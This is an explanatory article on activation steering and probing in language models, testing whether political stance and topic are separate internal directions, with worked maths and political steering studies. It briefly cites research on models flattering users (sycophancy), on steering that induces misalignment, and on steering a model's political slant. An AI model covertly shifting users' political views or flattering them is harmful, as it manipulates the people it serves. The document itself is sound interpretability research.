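# How to test whether ideology and topic are separate directions inside a language model

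## What it means to say that ideology and topic are separate

A large language model can argue either side of most political questions. Suppose a user asks one whether the minimum wage should go up. It could reply that an increase would raise the pay of the worst-paid workers at a cost employers can afford, or that it would lead employers to hire fewer of the least experienced workers. Both replies are about the minimum wage, but they take different sides.

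Researchers can push a model from one such reply towards the other by adding a fixed list of numbers to those it computes while writing. The reply changes sides, but its subject often stays the same. A common explanation is that ideology and topic are separate directions inside the model, at a right angle to each other. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "separate" means, because people use the word for claims that need quite different evidence.

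### Topic, stance, ideology and engagement

The topic of a text is what it is about, such as the minimum wage, abortion or how to bake bread. Its stance is the side it takes on that topic. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), a paper on steering models, follows the usual practice of classing a speaker as in favour of a target, against it or neutral. Stance is different from tone. The labelling guide in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) counts a user who calls the immigration debate exhausting and asks what is going on as neutral, even if the wording is irritable. It counts a user who asks only for the arguments on one side as taking that side, even if the user asserts nothing.

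Ideology is a pattern of stances that go together across many topics. An American who wants a higher minimum wage is more likely than average to want stricter gun laws, although a view on wages doesn't imply a view on guns. Political scientists measure this pattern in the US Congress with a score called DW-NOMINATE, which places each member between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) uses this score to look for ideology inside three open models. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this liberal-to-conservative dimension alone explains 83% of the variation in congressional voting.

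A vector that a researcher makes from the two minimum-wage replies initially represents only a stance on the minimum wage. A researcher who calls it an ideology vector is also predicting that it would shift the model's stance on guns and abortion. How far a change of stance on one topic carries over to others is an empirical question. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this question.

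Finally, engagement is whether a reply takes a side. A third reply to the minimum-wage question could be that some economists expect higher incomes, others expect fewer jobs, and much depends on the size of the rise. This reply takes no side. If steering turns it into the reply in favour, the topic stays the same and the model has stopped hedging, but it hasn't switched sides. Someone who scores only left and right will still record a move to the left. A vector that only made the model more opinionated could produce the same record if the model's opinions already leaned left. That condition is realistic, since *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization* found a left-leaning stance in most of the models it tested.

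A model's engagement can change a lot even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave several models a political questionnaire, with and without a prompt that framed the task politically. The models chose the neutral answer 37.93% of the time at baseline and 1.92% of the time under one such framing. This was done by prompting, without directly editing the models' internal numbers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) sorts replies into stances, hedges and refusals and keeps only the stances, reasoning that a hedge carries no information about which option a model prefers. That suits a study of preferences, but in a study of steering it would discard evidence of how often the model takes a stance, which steering may have changed.

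A model can also appear to turn against a position when it has become less likely to agree in general, if the evaluation tests only that position. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a steering vector meant to make a model less likely to agree with its user. On opinion questions with two comparable sides, agreement fell by 92% for one side and by 75% for the other.

### Activations, directions and the angle between them

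A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. It first turns each token into a vector, here a list of numbers, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models that Kim and colleagues studied, has 32. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate, where each layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix of its own and "writes" by adding its output back in. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

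An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Kim and colleagues use the word for the output of a single attention head, a part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, but the same logic applies. After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable that token is as the next one.

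The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where the length $\|a\|$ is the square root of $a\cdot a$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite ways, and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at a right angle. Because the lengths cancel, it compares directions only, a direction being a vector considered without its length.

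Two dimensions are enough to see what a right angle buys. Let the topic direction be $t=(4,3)$ and the stance direction $s=(3,-4)$. Their dot product is $12-12=0$, so the cosine is 0. Now take an activation $h=(2,1)$. Its dot product with $t$ is $8+3=11$. Add the stance vector and the activation becomes $(5,-3)$, whose dot product with $t$ is $20-9$, again 11. Had the stance vector been $(3,4)$ instead, its cosine with $t$ would have been $24/25=0.96$, and adding it would have raised the reading from 11 to 35. In general, for any strength $\alpha$,

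$$(h+\alpha s)\cdot t = h\cdot t+\alpha\,(s\cdot t),$$

and the last term vanishes exactly when $s$ and $t$ are orthogonal.

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations while it generates text, to change the output. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the usual way to make one, which is to take the average activation over one set of texts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. The paper also says that it is unclear precisely why steering works. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a vector that has the intended effect on some inputs can fail on others, or even have the opposite effect.

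A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that estimates some property of the text from an activation. Kim and colleagues, for instance, prompted models to write as particular members of Congress and trained probes to predict each member's DW-NOMINATE score. For members left out of the training, the best single probe's predictions in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. A linear probe is also a list of numbers, and researchers, including Kim and colleagues, often reuse it as a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) object in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object even when they have the same number of entries, because a steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, while a probe turns an activation into a measurement.

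Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, describe it informally as the idea that high-level concepts are directions in some representation space. One formal version, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), treats an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. On this view, the activation behind the first minimum-wage reply would be a minimum-wage vector, plus an in-favour vector, plus vectors for everything else about the text. This remains a hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, on which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week,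 which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any feature that fails the test is not one of the "some". They propose stating the hypothesis for one feature, in one model, at one place in that model, over one set of texts. Kim and colleagues provide evidence of this local kind for the liberal–conservative axis. They found that non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones (0.855 against 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat), though only in models of about 7 billion weights.

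### Three claims under one word

The geometric claim is that the stance direction $s$ and the topic direction $t$ extracted from a given model are orthogonal or nearly so, meaning that $\cos(s,t)$ is zero or close to it. Micah Bornfree bases the remark in *The Geometry of Revolution* that ideology is orthogonal to topic on this evidence. Checking the claim requires only the two vectors, with no need to generate text. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated random vectors are also nearly orthogonal. A right angle guarantees that adding $s$ does not change a measurement taken along $t$, as the small example showed.

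But the model's layers read the residual stream with their own matrices, not with $t$, and training fixed those matrices before anyone extracted a topic direction. The read-out claim is that later layers can read the topic from the residual stream without the stance affecting what they read. If a later layer uses a vector $b$ to pick up the topic, adding the stance vector changes its reading by $\alpha\,(b\cdot s)$. The claim therefore depends on the dot product of $s$ with $b$, not with $t$.

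In the general treatment in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), each feature has two vectors. The activation contains the representation vector in proportion to how strongly the feature is present, and the probe vector recovers that strength. For features to be readable without interference, each one's representation vector has to be roughly orthogonal to the other features' probe vectors, but it need not be orthogonal to their representation vectors. In one of the paper's illustrations, linear probes recover "cat" and "happy" perfectly even though their representation vectors are clearly not orthogonal, so the read-out claim can be true when the geometric claim is false.

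A successful topic probe does not establish the read-out claim either. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that an observer can decode from an activation as "logically distinct" from a feature that the model uses to produce its output. If a probe identifies the minimum wage as the topic both before and after steering, that shows the information can still be decoded. Testing whether the later layers read it from the same place requires an intervention on the model.

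The behavioural claim is that steering the stance does not change how much the output text discusses the subject. Replies about the minimum wage go on discussing it as much as before, and a recipe for bread does not start to mention it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a formal counterpart, "causal selectivity", as the condition that adding the direction for one attribute leaves the probability of another attribute unchanged. Applying the behavioural claim to whole replies also requires a definition of "amount". Kim and colleagues found that on some issues, especially gun control and climate change, their models wrote much longer texts when steered towards the liberal side than towards the conservative side. The longer texts on gun control could contain more discussion of it by word count, yet devote the same share of their sentences to it.

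The geometric claim alone does not imply either of the other two. It relates two vectors that a researcher chose at one layer, while the read-out claim depends on the vectors that the model's later layers use. The behavioural claim also depends on everything the model computes after the layer where someone adds the stance vector, and that computation as a whole is not linear. Each new word in the reply also depends on the words already written, so a small shift in the first sentence can change what the rest of the reply is about.

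## How a stance direction and a topic direction are extracted

The usual way to get a stance direction is difference of means, the same method that produces most steering vectors. It takes the model's average activation on texts that argue one side of a question and subtracts its average activation on texts that argue the other side.

### Difference of means, step by step

Extracting a stance direction starts with a contrast pair, two texts meant to differ in only one respect, here the side they take. An example is "Congress should raise the minimum wage" and "Congress should not raise the minimum wage". Activation Addition, an early method, uses only one pair. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it as subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's and steering with the result. That vector includes every incidental difference between the two prompts,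 such as the word "not". Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, which shrinks differences peculiar to one pair but keeps those common to all of them, including "not" if it always appears on the same side.

The researcher then runs each text through the model and stores one activation for it, which means choosing a layer and a token. The last token is a common choice because the model has by then processed everything before it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, worked with questions that had an answer attached, and read layer 13 of Llama2-7B chat at the answer's token. With $N$ pairs, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the activations of the two texts in pair $i$, the stance vector is

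$$s=\frac1N\sum_i a_i-\frac1N\sum_i b_i=\frac1N\sum_i (a_i-b_i).$$

The two forms are equal, so shuffling which text on one side is paired with which text on the other does not change $s$. Writing the texts in pairs is still useful because it makes both sides cover the same subjects.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs for each direction. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly chosen samples varied widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples in the same prompt format had cosines above 0.99 with each other. When they kept the samples but changed the format, for instance by adding an instruction or worked examples, the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A direction estimated precisely from a large sample may therefore still be specific to the prompt format.

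### What the subtraction leaves behind

To see what ends up in $s$, write the activation for a text on topic $k$ that takes side $j$ as a sum:

$$h=b+t_k+s_j+m_{k,j}+\text{noise}.$$

The baseline $b$ is common to all texts. The topic part $t_k$ depends only on the subject, the stance part $s_j$ depends only on the side, and the mixed part $m_{k,j}$ depends on both. For example, the mixed part might contain whatever is specific to opposing abortion beyond being about abortion and being conservative. Writing activations this way assumes very little, because the mixed part contains whatever the other parts leave out. The substantive claim is that $m$ is small, which means that topic and stance simply add up.

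Now let $p_k$ be the share of side A's texts that are about topic $k$, and $q_k$ the share of side B's. Averaging each side and subtracting gives

$$\mu_A-\mu_B=(s_A-s_B)+\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,t_k+\sum_k (p_k\,m_{k,A}-q_k\,m_{k,B}),$$

with the noise averaged away. The baseline always cancels. The topic part cancels only if both sides cover the same topics in the same proportions, barring a coincidence among the topic vectors. The mixed part can survive even then. If all the texts are about abortion, nothing in the data can tell it apart from $s_A-s_B$, and the result is a vector for a stance on abortion.

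Suppose that all the texts are about either crime or taxes. Crime accounts for 60% of side A's texts and 30% of side B's, so taxes account for 40% and 70%. The topic term is then

$$0.3\,t_{\text{crime}}-0.3\,t_{\text{taxes}}=0.3\,(t_{\text{crime}}-t_{\text{taxes}}).$$

The "stance" vector therefore still contains 0.3 times the crime direction, which is the vector from taxes to crime. How much this matters depends on the lengths of the vectors. Suppose the crime direction has length 10, the true stance difference has length 4, and the two are at right angles, and ignore the mixed part. The leftover topic difference then has length 3 and the extracted vector has length 5, so the extracted vector's cosine with the crime direction is 3/5, or 0.6. A researcher might conclude that the model links this ideology to crime, when the 0.6 came entirely from the choice of texts.

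The researcher has to equalise the proportions, or compute the difference within each topic and then average the differences. Collecting more texts in the same proportions would reduce the noise but not the 0.3.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created this kind of imbalance. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one of five topic clusters. They made a vector from the skewed data by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean. This vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The concepts were not political and a 90% skew is severe, but the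 experiment shows that an imbalance in the data can dominate a vector and make it worse at steering.

Another option is to remove the topic afterwards. If $u$ is a topic direction of length 1, then $v-u(u\cdot v)$ is the vector $v$ without its component along $u$. This raised the score to 0.583, but it requires a good estimate of $u$. It also makes the cosine with $u$ exactly 0 by construction, so that zero isn't evidence that the model represents stance and topic separately.

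The same problem arises with properties other than topic. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that contrast a model's successes on a reasoning task with its failures. The successes almost all had the answer "contradiction" and the failures "entailment", so the difference would likely capture a preference for one answer word. One of the paper's remedies is to balance the successes and failures by answer. Balancing political texts by topic requires first identifying their topics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) does this for training data. It samples 3,000 left- and right-leaning documents from each dataset, groups them by topic automatically, and compares the 20 most frequent topics on each side. A similar comparison would reveal the crime imbalance described above.

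### Two vectors from one set of texts

A researcher who wants to compare stance with topic needs a vector for each. Both can come from the same texts, with the addition of some unrelated text whose mean activation is $\mu_0$:

$$s=\mu_A-\mu_B,\qquad t=\tfrac12(\mu_A+\mu_B)-\mu_0.$$

The stance vector runs from one side to the other. The topic vector runs from unrelated text to the point midway between the sides.

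The midpoint can differ from the average of all the political texts. If 70% of them were on side A, that average would be $0.7\mu_A+0.3\mu_B$, which equals the midpoint plus $0.2\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$. The topic vector would then include a fifth of the stance vector. Giving $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ equal weight avoids this.

Substituting the additive model shows what the topic vector contains. For matched texts on topic $k$, and leaving the mixed part aside,

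$$t=(t_k-t_0)+\tfrac12(s_A+s_B),$$

where $t_0$ is the topic part of the unrelated text, assumed to take no side. The last term is zero if the two stance parts are exact opposites. They may not be, because texts on both sides take a side, and a recipe for bread doesn't. If the model represents engagement, then some of it ends up in the "topic" vector. Unrelated texts that also argue a case, say for sourdough over ordinary yeast, would remove most of it.

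The choice of unrelated text also affects how similar topic vectors are to each other. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) built directions for hundreds of AxBench concepts, using the same concept-free answers as negative examples for every concept in a genre. Directions within a genre were strongly aligned, with a median cosine of 0.73. Topic vectors for abortion and taxes could also look similar because they share the same negative examples, such as recipes.

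One alternative is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes as a common heuristic when no matched texts exist. Including the target texts in that mean does no harm to the direction. If they make up a share $p$ of the dataset, with mean $\mu_1$, and the rest has mean $\mu_2$, then

$$\mu_1-\big(p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_2\big)=(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

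The vector is shorter but points the same way.

### Why a trained probe can point elsewhere

Instead of subtracting averages, a researcher can train a probe to tell the sides apart. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each activation $h$ a score $w\cdot h+c$ and converts it into a probability that the text is on side A. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ so that the probabilities best fit the labels. Many researchers then take $w$ as the stance direction.

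A probe trained to classify texts by side can learn a very different direction from the difference of means. Suppose the means of sides A and B differ by $(1,0)$, and the texts also vary a lot along $(3,1)$ for a reason unrelated to their side, perhaps how formal they are. Scoring texts along $(1,0)$ works badly, because each unit of formality moves the score by 3 while the side moves it by only 1. Scoring along $(1,-3)$ works much better, because its dot product with $(3,1)$ is $3-3=0$, so formality doesn't affect the score, and its dot product with $(1,0)$ is still 1. The probe will end up close to $(1,-3)$, whose cosine with the difference of means is $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32.

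In general, if both sides vary around their means in the same way, logistic regression with unlimited data converges to

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance, records how the activations vary within a side. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, proves this and treats it as a weakness of logistic regression for finding the direction that represents a feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) puts it more neutrally, in line with Yao and colleagues' distinction between a measurement and a displacement: one vector serves to predict the label and the other to intervene.

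Difference of means and logistic regression can produce very different directions, even when both separate the same two classes. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model follows its developer's instructions or its user's when the two conflict. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute cosine between the difference of means and the logistic-regression weights averaged 0.069 across layers, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Yet both predicted which instruction the model would follow, with peak balanced accuracies of 0.81 and 0.92, respectively.

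The direction that separates the classes best is not always the best one for steering. In *The Geometry of Truth*, adding the difference of means usually changed the model's true-or-false answers more than adding the probe's weights did, often by a wide margin in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by less in the 70-billion one. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised the rate at which the model followed the developer from 0.132 to 0.530 by steering with the average of four logistic-regression probe directions, one for each kind of conflict. The difference of means corrected by $\Sigma^{-1}$ separated the classes best but raised that rate only to 0.156. An angle between "the stance direction" and another direction is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which method produced the stance direction.

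### What matched pairs and persona prompts let in

The additive model shows why researchers want matched texts, but texts matched by topic still differ in other ways. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, made one of the larger political datasets. They took 970 news headlines on 17 topics from AllSides and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about each event. They used the roughly 10,000 resulting statements to extract directions from eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

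Both sides respond to the same events, so subtraction largely cancels the broad topic. It leaves in how GPT-4o portrays each side's way of talking. The two sides may also focus on different parts of the same subject. For example, a statement against abortion is more likely to mention the fetus, while one in favour is more likely to mention the woman's doctor. Subtraction keeps that difference too, and it is partly a matter of definition whether it counts as part of the stance or as a smaller topic.

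The stance direction also depends on how left and right are defined. Hu and colleagues defined them separately for four policy areas. In the civil area, which includes guns and abortion, left means liberty and right means authority. A request to argue for liberty on guns could produce a defence of gun ownership, which would count as left here even though it is a conservative position in American politics.

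Some methods of pairing undo the matching. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) built pairs from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. To ensure a strong contrast, it kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) had a cosine below 0.15. But two sentences on opposite sides of one question tend to have similar embeddings, since they share most of their content. This rule therefore favours pairs about different subjects, and the extracted vector then reflects the difference in subject as well as stance. The paper also illustrates how loosely people treat the choice of method, since its diagram shows a difference of means while its main text describes the weights of a logistic regression.

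Persona prompts are another way to hold the topic constant. The researcher gives the model the same question or opening words twice and changes only the description of the character it is to play. In *Dialz*, a software toolkit for steering (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), the default instruction begins "Act as if you are extremely", followed by one of two contrasting descriptions, which for politics could be "liberal" and "conservative".

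The activations still differ in more than stance, because they also reflect the descriptive word itself and whatever else the model associates with such a person, which could include a manner of speaking, a region or a religion. The word "extremely" adds a common element to both sides, which cancels in $s$ but stays in $t$. A persona can also affect answers on some issues more than others. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models many different personas and had them answer the Political Compass questions. Groups of personas with a common theme shifted the answers mainly on particular issues, in directions that fitted the theme, rather than generally to one side. A vector from a few personas may therefore be strongest on the issues associated with those personas.

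### Tam's partisan probe

Party labels give the least controlled of these contrasts. The partisan probe in Wendy Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) is a good example because she also examined what the probe's direction contained. She used 190,491 tweets posted by sitting members of the US Congress between September 2016 and February 2023, and labeled each with its author's party. She ran every tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, stored the last token's activation at each of the model's 32 layers, and trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer to predict the party.

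She measured the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a probe scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At layer 18, where she later steered the model, the probe reached 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of training. The difference of means at that layer reached only 0.715.

This gap could arise even if the model represented partisanship along a single direction, although Tam reads it as a sign of several dimensions. The probe's weights are also a single direction, and scores along it give an AUC of 0.945. In the formality example, the side differed along only one direction, yet it was read poorly along the difference of means and well along the probe. A large amount of variation unrelated to party is enough to produce the gap, and 190,000 tweets on every subject that Congress discusses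 would contain plenty of it. Hu and colleagues' matched statements give this explanation some support, because the gap there was much smaller. The average best accuracy in Llama3-8B was 0.92 for the difference of means and 0.96 for the probe. The comparison is loose, since accuracy is not AUC, and statements that GPT-4o wrote to express a side are easier to classify than real tweets.

Labeling tweets by party does not balance the topics between the two groups. If Republicans tweet more about the border and Democrats more about voting rights, a probe can gain accuracy by detecting those subjects, whichever side the tweet takes on them. It can also use cues to the date and who was in power, since members of the opposition attack the president of the day, and cues to personal style, because the same few hundred people wrote all the tweets.

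To look inside the direction, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h\approx b_d+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $b_d$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, or feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Each feature is meant to correspond to something a person can recognise. Tam trained a second probe on the values $z_i$, ranked the features by the size of their weights in that probe, and read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each top feature.

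Several of the top features mix an issue with a political side. According to *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up paper, feature 27872 responds to crime and inflation framing, and 29 of its top 30 tweets lean Republican. Feature 12677 responds to social-justice advocacy on abortion and guns, and 28 of its top 30 lean Democratic. Such a feature could represent the issue, with the party split reflecting who tweets about it, or one party's way of talking about the issue, which would be the mixed part of the additive model. Distinguishing these would require checking whether feature 27872 is active on Democratic tweets about crime. Feature 12677 doesn't fit either description neatly, because in the base model, before assistant training, it was also active on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

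Tam's top-ranked features might change with regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength the researcher chooses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features with the largest weights in probes of truthfulness depended heavily on regularisation, and left logistic regression out of its main analysis for that reason.

The direction also picks up format. Feature 32143 is most active on tweets with numbered points, cited statistics and formal wording, on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Tam reports the party split for 20 top tweets, of which 18 were Republican, so formal wording counts slightly towards a Republican score. On 84 test prompts to the Instruct model, this feature supplied 79.4% of the small net amount that dictionary features added to the average partisan score. The five features with recognisable political content, including those for crime and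 abortion, were not active on any of the 84. A reply that takes no side can therefore get a positive score on this direction because of its layout.

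## What happens when a stance vector is added

Adding a stance vector to a model's activations also adds any other features that the subtraction left in the vector. If the vector partly encodes formal wording and the topic of crime, steering pushes the reply towards those too. But a steered reply about the minimum wage often stays on that topic, and several of the reasons have little to do with the angle between the stance and topic directions.

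### Why the subject can survive

Suppose a researcher adds a stance vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to the output of layer 18 in a 32-layer model, at every token of the reply. The activation $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$, and layers 19 to 32 process the changed activation. For each new token, layers 1 to 18 process the prompt and the reply so far, and identify the subject as they would without steering. The vector can affect these layers only through the words the model has already generated.

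The upper layers can also get the subject from the prompt, because attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector from the current activation and a key vector from each earlier activation. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. If the question contains the words "minimum wage" and the researcher steers only the reply, the activations for those two words don't change. A head that would have copied information from them can still do so, as long as the steered query still matches their keys.

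If a later layer reads the topic along $w$, adding $\alpha v$ changes the reading by $\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$. Suppose an activation of length 10 has a topic reading of 4, and $w$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with $v$. An addition of length 3 changes the reading by 0.3, or 7.5%, and one of length 10 changes it by 1, or 25%. A slight overlap that does no visible harm at low strength can therefore matter at high strength.

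For much the same reasons, adding a random vector of modest length would probably not change the subject of a reply either. So if a reply stays on its subject, that is weak evidence that the stance vector is special.

### What normalisation does to the sum

The formula for the reading leaves out a step. Before most of its computations, a language model normalises the activation. In Llama models, each part of a layer first divides the activation by its length, then multiplies the result by fixed numbers learned in training. Leaving those numbers aside, the reading after steering is proportional to

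$$\frac{w\cdot h+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)}{\|h+\alpha v\|}.$$

Even if $w\cdot v=0$, the denominator depends on $v$. If $v$ is orthogonal to the activation and the added vector is $\rho$ times as long as the activation, then by Pythagoras the sum is $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ times as long, so normalisation shrinks the original activation by that factor.

| Length of the addition, relative to the activation | Size of the existing components after normalisation | Cosine of the new activation with $v$ |
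|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.989 | 0.148 |
| 30% | 0.958 | 0.287 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 100% | 0.707 | 0.707 |

A stance vector at a right angle to the topic therefore still weakens the topic. It weakens every other existing component in the same proportion, so the minimum wage stays as strong relative to bread as it was before, while both become weaker relative to the stance.

To see how this could affect the text, suppose the model scored its vocabulary directly from the steered activation, and that before steering "wage" scored 3 higher than some off-topic word. Exponentiating the difference gives the odds between the two words, which were $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. Shrinking the difference to 0.958 of its size lowers the odds to about 18 to 1, and shrinking it to 0.707 lowers them to about 8 to 1. In a real model, the layers between the steered activation and the output could offset this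 drop or add to it.

Steering in opposite directions can have unequal effects. If the activation already has a cosine of 0.2 with $v$, adding 30% of its length along $v$ shrinks the components at right angles to $v$ to 0.909 of their size after normalization. Subtracting the same amount enlarges them slightly, to 1.015 of their size, because it cancels part of the activation's existing component along $v$.

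Adding a stance vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied the two separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but no political concepts. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the raw activations, while probes given only the length did barely better than chance. The information about these concepts is therefore in the proportions between an activation's components, which adding a vector changes.

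Aparin and Gaintseva next rotated each activation to a chosen cosine with the concept direction and varied its length while keeping that cosine fixed. At a cosine of 0.7, making the result 20% longer than the original activation, rather than the same length, cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. The concept scores moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that at a fixed length the concept crowds out other information. The arithmetic is at least consistent with this, since a cosine of 0.7 leaves only $\sqrt{1-0.49}$, or 0.71, of the length for everything else.

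Normalisation complicates the finding because it removes differences in the activation's length before the next part of the model receives it. Length could still matter later, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream without normalising the stream itself, and an output of a given size changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. This would also make length affect fluency, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from crowding.

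The strength of an addition is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation. Adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by about 17 degrees, but the same vector turns an activation of length 20 by less than 9 degrees. The political experiments measure strength in different units, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Essays on nine issues

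Kim and colleagues steered the outputs of individual attention heads. For each head they took the probe $\theta$ that they had fitted to lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores, and replaced the head's output $x$ with

$$x+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ is an estimate of how much the head's outputs vary. The layer multiplies this output by a matrix $Q$ before adding it to the residual stream, so what enters the stream is $\alpha\sigma Q\theta$. An angle between $\theta$ and some other probe on the same head would not necessarily be the angle between their effects on the stream.

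They steered between 16 and 96 heads at once and had the models write about nine issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. Using three models, six head counts and seven steering strengths from −30 to 30, they generated 1,134 essays. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. On 21 of the essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people of mixed politics (intraclass correlation 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

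Steering worked in all three models, though to different degrees. When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.40 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.38 in Vicuna-7b. The correlation was positive on all nine issues, highest on immigration and abortion and lower on free speech and trust in science.

The effect depended strongly on which layers the vectors were added to. In Llama-2-7b-chat, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.54, and steering heads in the remaining layers gave −0.02. If the vectors simply made certain words more likely at the output, adding them late should have had some effect. It had almost none, which suggests that the change of stance depends on what the later layers compute from the addition. The late heads have their own probes, so the comparison changes the vectors as well as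 the layers, and the difference may not be due to the layers alone.

Kim and colleagues measured slant, length and coherence, but not topic. Their prompt also supplied the opening words of every essay, "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that", with the issue filled in, so each essay began on topic regardless of the steering. The essays were also short, which left limited room to change the subject. The clearest loss of topic is among the texts they excluded, where it accompanied a loss of coherence. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. At −50, Mistral responded to a request about abortion with repetitive text about access to healthcare and people who "are not able to work".

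The subject can also shift slightly within an issue. In a further test, Llama-2-7b-chat used a list of facts in the prompt to write about two events that came after its training data ended: the ADVANCE Act, an American law to promote nuclear energy, and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. The correlations between strength and slant were 0.48 and 0.47, with 21 essays on each event.

In the published examples on the nuclear law, the essays at −20 and 20 both support the law but cover different parts of the subject. The essay at −20 covers emissions and communities hurt by environmental damage, while the one at 20 covers energy security and dependence on Russia and China. Checking only whether the essays are about nuclear energy would show no change of topic, although checking for foreign policy would show a large one.

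Zhang (2026) extends this method in a master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, and found that new subject matter appeared along with the stance. The model was asked to rewrite 240 political statements to make them neutral. At a strength of −30, its rewrite of a statement about privacy and students' safety added a reference to "systemic oppression and discrimination". At +30, its rewrite of the same statement was incoherent. Zhang used GPT-5 to classify the rewrites from left to right but did not have their topics scored.

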